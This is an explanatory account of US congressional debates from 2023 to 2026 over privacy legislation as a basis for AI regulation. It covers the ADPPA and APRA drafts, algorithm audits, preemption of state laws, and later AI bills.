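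Kak worried that companies would be "essentially grading their own homework". She wanted them to publish assessments before releasing a model, and she didn't want AI developers alone to decide what the assessments measured. In their written testimony, she and Myers West asked for independent evaluators, such as researchers, civil society groups or federal agencies, to test systems outside laboratory conditions and keep testing them after release. They said companies should face penalties if they failed to prevent the harms these evaluators found, and should abandon a system if its design made the harm inevitable.

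Espinel's objection accurately described 2023, but it is a reason to create a standard and accredit auditors. She said herself that some pieces were missing "at the moment". Her objection also applies less to evaluation by federal agencies, since Congress could give them the job directly. Kak and Myers West partly recognized a weakness in Kak's proposal when they warned that any audit could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that helped companies avoid liability. An outside auditor that depends on a company for its fees could easily produce such an audit.

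The ADPPA was closer to Espinel's position, since companies would have assessed their own algorithms and the bill did not require the FTC to test anything. Elsewhere, the bill let a vendor that processed data for other businesses hire a "qualified and independent assessor" to examine its safeguards against an accepted standard. The drafters were apparently comfortable with independent assessment where such standards existed, which fits Espinel's explanation of why AI was different.

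Espinel also asked the committee not to apply the ban on discrimination to vendors, because they might not know what data a customer had used to make a decision. Many of BSA's members are vendors. Under her change, if a bank used a vendor's biased system to reject applicants, the bank and not the vendor would be responsible under this provision. That may be fair if the bank caused the bias. But if the vendor built it in, the bank may have no way to find it, which strengthens the case for Kak's independent evaluators.

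### A floor or a ceiling?

Krikorian saw the ADPPA as a minimum that could be added to, and he wanted Congress to invite others to work out what protections their communities needed. He didn't mention preemption, but states are an obvious place to try out such protections, and a federal law that overrode state laws would rule many of them out.

Leibowitz accepted that states could be "laboratories of democracy" but thought a federal AI law would be far better than a patchwork of state ones. His argument for a single national privacy standard depends on that standard being high, and he considered the ADPPA stronger than any state's law. Quaadman wanted a national law with full preemption, mainly to give businesses certainty, and warned against limits on data. A law that overrode state rules but put few limits on data could leave people in the stricter states with less protection than they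 already had.

The ADPPA fell between these positions. Besides civil rights laws, it would have preserved state laws on facial recognition and the Illinois law behind the Clearview settlement. Its effect on state AI laws would have been harder to predict. For example, according to IAPP, a bill passed by Colorado's legislature in 2024 required developers and deployers to avoid algorithmic discrimination in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. Colorado could have defended this as a civil rights law, but a company could have argued that section 207 already covered the subject, and the courts would have had to decide.

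A ceiling is also riskier for AI than for most subjects, because Congress would have to keep raising it as the technology changed. The ADPPA would have let the FTC add new types of sensitive data by regulation, but adding permissible purposes or creating a general set of duties for chatbots would have required another act of Congress.

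## What happened to the argument in the 2024 privacy bill and afterwards?

Six months after the October hearing, the subcommittee had a new privacy bill to consider, the draft American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It took up the draft on 17 April 2024, along with nine other bills. Five of these were about children, and another was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Schakowsky had supported in October. A lobbying firm's notes, Tiber Creek Group's *Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans' Data Privacy Rights* (2024), carry the hearing's own title and list six witnesses:

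- Ava Smithing of the Young People's Alliance;
- Maureen Ohlhausen, a former FTC commissioner who co-chaired the 21st Century Privacy Coalition, an industry group;
- Katherine Kuehn of the National Technology Security Coalition;
- Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank;
- Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT);
- David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

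None of the October witnesses returned in April, and most of the questions were about children, advertising, data brokers and lawsuits. Jain was the main witness to repeat the October argument. He and a colleague, Eric Null, had signed CDT's letter for the October hearing, in which they called a privacy law the first step against AI's harms (Null and Jain, 2023). In *Testimony of Samir C. Jain*, Jain (2024) called such a law "a necessary foundation for addressing artificial intelligence" and reused the letter's example of an AI system that targets people researching weight loss.

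Like Kak and Myers West, Jain argued that AI gave companies another reason to collect too much data, since a developer may want a large dataset before deciding what the system is for. Jain also raised the problem of what people type into chatbots, which the October witnesses had barely mentioned. Someone may tell a chatbot far more about their health than they would enter into a search engine, especially if the chatbot is designed to encourage intimate conversation.

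Brody was more concerned with how algorithms affect people. Brody's *House Energy & Commerce Subcommittee Issues Testimony From Lawyers' Committee* cites, as its main evidence on lending, a review of more than two million mortgage applications, which found that approval algorithms were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. Brody also pointed to gaps in civil rights law that allow an online retailer to charge women higher prices or refuse to sell to Christians. A ban on discriminatory uses of personal data would close some of these gaps.

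Brody supported the APRA but wanted to change its rules on algorithms. The April draft exempted advertising aimed at "underrepresented populations" from the discrimination ban, and Brody warned that this could permit "whites only" retail ads. The draft also defined an algorithm so broadly that it covered any use of a computer. Brody proposed a narrower definition and a two-stage test. A company would first check whether its system could plausibly cause harm, and would have to bring in an independent auditor only if it could. This would have spared harmless software from further review, but it went further than Espinel, who had told the subcommittee in October that outside audits were unnecessary.

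Republicans at the hearing were not hostile to rules on algorithms. Rodgers asked whether companies should have to conduct impact assessments, and Frederick said yes. That morning, the Republican majority had promoted the APRA in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Witness Spotlight*, arguing in part that it would require companies to review their algorithms for dangers to children. Frederick called data privacy "the lynchpin" of all technology legislation, a broader claim than any October witness had made for it.

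In his *Opening Statement* (2024), Pallone said the committee should examine whether the draft bill reflected what Congress had learned about AI, "particularly generative AI", since the ADPPA. The later versions suggest that the draft mostly did not reflect this.

### The algorithm rules in three versions of the bill

Like the ADPPA, the first version, released on 7 April, banned discrimination and required large data holders to assess their algorithms. It also added a right to opt out of algorithms, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the main differences between the two bills. As Brody described it, people could refuse to let an algorithm use their personal data to make a consequential decision about them. This went further than the impact assessments, because an applicant could use the right without waiting for a regulator to act.

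The April draft was also a little stricter about deletion. The ADPPA would have let a company refuse a deletion request that was prohibitively costly. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Privacy Rights Act Discussion Draft* (2024) instead required that compliance be "demonstrably impossible due to technology or cost", and the company would have had to give the person who asked a detailed explanation and delete whatever it could. A developer might still have used this exception to avoid retraining a model.

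The second version of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), dated 21 May, dropped the advertising exception that Brody had attacked. Companies could still use data on race or sex to test their own systems for bias, choose people for market research, or expand a pool of applicants or customers. The last of these might still have allowed some of the same advertising, since a company could say that ads shown only to one group were expanding its pool.

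This draft would have required a large data holder to assess any algorithm it used to make, or help make, a consequential decision, both on deployment and every year after that. The holder would have to explain why the data was representative and appropriate, how it monitored the system, and what harm the system could do to people because of their race, sex or other protected characteristics, because they were minors, or because of their party registration. The algorithm's developer would have to evaluate the design before release, describe the types of training data and how it had collected them, and help its large customers get the information they needed for their own assessments.

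Companies could do this work themselves or hire a "certified independent auditor", who would report to the company. The drafters thus let companies make the choice that Kak and Espinel had argued over. The assessments also applied only to algorithms used for consequential decisions. A general chatbot that gave someone dangerous medical advice would not have needed one, so Pallone's question about generative AI remained largely unanswered.

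The subcommittee approved this draft on 23 May and sent it to the full committee. On 25 June Rodgers, Pallone, Bilirakis and Schakowsky, the four members who had introduced the ADPPA, introduced a third version as H.R. 8818 (U.S. Congress, *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024*, 2024). This version no longer included the discrimination ban, the algorithm assessments or the opt-out from automated decisions.

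### Why the civil rights rules went, and why it did not help

A Wikipedia article, *American Privacy Rights Act*, describes the June changes as a trade in which Democrats got a bill that preempted fewer state laws, and Republicans who wanted the civil rights protections and AI rules removed got that. This account is secondhand, but it fits the text and would explain why two Democrats put their names to a bill without provisions they had defended for two years.

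Civil rights groups had backed the bill largely because of provisions the sponsors later cut. In April, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, through its Center for Civil Rights and Technology, had welcomed the APRA for prohibiting discriminatory uses of data and requiring companies to test algorithms for bias. The Lawyers' Committee opposed the new version and urged members to vote no.

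H.R. 8818 kept the data minimization rules, so it would still have restricted some of the personal data that companies could use to train AI. It would have done much less about the AI systems themselves. A bank could have followed every privacy rule in the bill and still used a model that rejected Black applicants more often, and the bill would not have required the bank to check for the problem. Laws against lending discrimination would still have applied, but Brody's example of the online retailer shows that anti-discrimination laws do not cover everything.

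The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers Announces Full Committee Markup of 11 Bills* listed H.R. 8818 for markup on 27 June, but the committee canceled the markup that day. According to the Wikipedia article, Republican leaders had reportedly signaled that they would not let the bill advance whatever the committee decided, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, objected to its private right of action. The June cuts had not changed that provision.

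The APRA's provisions on lawsuits disappointed both sides. It would have let people sue as soon as it took effect, while the ADPPA would have made them wait two years. But Brody objected that the APRA let people sue only over transfers of their sensitive data, while the ADPPA had also covered its collection, processing and retention. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed the APRA because it relied on private lawsuits, failed to create a single national standard, and restricted how companies could use data. Conservatives weren't united on private lawsuits. Frederick had told the subcommittee in April that a private right of action was critical for holding companies accountable.

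Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the subcommittee, later said the Speaker and the majority leader "caved" the moment large technology companies started lobbying against the bill. The Chamber's letter shows that business groups were lobbying, and it contains the same complaint about lawsuits that Scalise made. But it doesn't show that the lobbying changed anyone's mind, since Republicans had objected to private lawsuits in privacy bills for years.

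The day after the canceled markup, Huddleston (2024), of the libertarian Cato Institute, warned a congressional task force on AI that a "highly regulatory approach to data privacy" could obstruct the development of AI, and singled out data minimization. This was nearly the opposite of the privacy-first argument. Krikorian had acknowledged the same tension in October and still wanted a privacy law, whereas Huddleston preferred rules aimed at specific harms.

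### Did the October hearing influence the bill?

Much of the APRA resembles what the October witnesses asked for, but most of the resemblance comes from older sources. The Congressional Research Service found that the bill borrowed "a substantial amount" from the ADPPA, which the committee approved 15 months before those witnesses testified. The APRA required bias testing in almost the same areas that Espinel listed as high-risk uses. These are the traditional subjects of civil rights law, so the drafters could have chosen them without her suggestion.

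Espinel asked in October for separate duties for developers and deployers, and the May draft moved in that direction by giving developers a duty to help their customers. But Brody made the same request in April, five weeks before the draft appeared. Either could have influenced it, and so could someone who never testified.

The April hearing's connection to the bill is better documented. At the hearing, Pallone asked for a way to make every data broker delete a person's data with one request, and for a ban on targeted advertising to children. Jain supported both proposals, and the May draft included them. In *Pallone Opening Remarks at Subcommittee Markup of Three Bills* (Pallone, 2024), Pallone credited Rodgers with "inserting language" to address Democratic priorities. Neither change was about AI. No similar statement seems to connect a provision of the APRA to the October testimony, and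 the clearest documented link is Jain, who made CDT's argument on both occasions.

### What outlived the bill

The APRA expired in January 2025, and the parts that had been negotiated together proceeded separately. Children's privacy made the most progress. In September 2024 the full committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act and an update of the children's privacy law, as reported in Tech Policy Press' *Pair of Child Online Safety Bills Advance*. The Senate had already passed a combined version 91 to 3, but the House did not take it up before that Congress ended.

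Schakowsky had wanted in October 2023 to bring AI into the privacy bill, but the algorithm rules reappeared in a separate AI bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024*, which Senator Ed Markey sponsored, has sections on discrimination, on evaluating algorithms before and after deployment, and on the relationship between developers and deployers. Yvette Clarke, the New York Democrat who had questioned Brody about the advertising exception, sponsored a House version in 2025.

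General privacy legislation started over. Rodgers had retired, and Brett Guthrie of Kentucky became chair of the full committee. In February 2025 he and John Joyce of Pennsylvania set up an all-Republican privacy working group, which asked the public for advice on a new bill. In response, Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) made much the same case as it had in 2023, urging the group to keep the data minimization rules of the ADPPA and the APRA. It cited a poll in which 72 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats supported limiting companies to the data they need to provide their service, which suggests that the earlier bills did not fail for lack of voter support.

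### The fight over state AI laws

By then the committee's Republicans had a more urgent aim for AI. In May 2025 they added a 10-year ban on most state AI laws to the party's budget bill. A week later, on 21 May, the subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. It was now called the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, but Bilirakis was still chair and Schakowsky was still ranking member. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), lists four witnesses: Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Marc Bhargava of the investment firm General Catalyst, and Kak, who opposed the ban and was the only October witness to return.

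Bilirakis had argued in 2023 that AI needed a privacy law as its foundation, but his opening statement in 2025 did not ask for one. He said that AI was "already regulated by longstanding laws that protect consumers" and that Congress should be careful about adding to them, because heavy regulation could stop small startups and let China take the lead. He mentioned privacy law only as a warning, comparing the European Union's AI Act to the "innovation-chilling effects" of its General Data Protection Regulation.

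In 2023, Kak and Myers West had argued from a similar premise for stronger laws, but Bilirakis now used it to argue for restraint. His version of the premise was weaker because the general privacy law that was supposed to provide much of the protection still did not exist, and many of the laws that did protect people's data were state laws.

Schakowsky called the 10-year ban "reckless" and said the right length was "zero time". Trahan, who spoke in the rest of Schakowsky's time, accused Republicans of killing the privacy bill and then offering the technology industry an "unprecedented giveaway". She agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but argued that the ban would make Congress less likely to act, since companies that no longer had to worry about the states would have little reason to want a federal law.

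This strong objection marks the main difference from the earlier preemption debate. The ADPPA and the APRA would have overridden many state privacy laws but given people federal rights in return. The 2025 ban would have taken away the states' AI laws without Congress putting anything comparable in their place. Democrats who had accepted preemption in the privacy bills could therefore consistently oppose the ban.

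The House passed the budget bill, including the ban, the day after the hearing. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The privacy-first approach still had support. At a Senate hearing that summer, which Tech Policy Press published as *US Senate Hearing on Safeguarding Americans' Online Data*, the opening speaker said that a national privacy framework should ensure that AI systems used people's data responsibly. In the House, protections for children again advanced faster than protections for everyone else. Bilirakis's subcommittee sent all 18 child online safety bills to the full committee on 11 December 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*). The parties disagreed over preemption on these bills too. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said that Congress "should not put a ceiling on kids' protections at the state level" (K-12 Dive).

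### Two drafts in one week

In June 2026 the House got a new draft on each subject within two days. On 3 June an Energy and Commerce panel held a hearing on a Republican privacy bill. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) lists witnesses from BSA, the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, and a former privacy enforcer from the Texas attorney general's office. Supporters called the draft a sensible extension of the nearly two dozen existing state privacy laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Opponents said it favored companies over consumers. In 2024 EPIC had praised the APRA for its strong data minimization, so the sides disagreed more than they had when Rodgers and Pallone worked on a bill together.

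The next day Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also sat on the subcommittee, released a draft AI law. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft also required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

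Trahan had attacked the 10-year ban a year before she put her name to this draft. The new freeze was much shorter, covered a narrower set of laws and came with federal duties for developers, which answered part of her complaint. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours.

The draft also shows how much the debate had changed since the October hearing, less than three years earlier. Two members of the same subcommittee were now proposing regular audits of the leading developers, without requiring a privacy law first. They had in mind catastrophic risks that no witness at the hearing had discussed.

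Getting either kind of bill to a vote was still difficult. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (Captain Compliance, 2026), published by a compliance company, counted 49 federal privacy bills that month. That count is a better sign of how many members want to be seen working on privacy than of any one bill's chances.

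As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted a general privacy law or a law overriding state AI laws. Bills that have not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, as the ADPPA and the APRA did.
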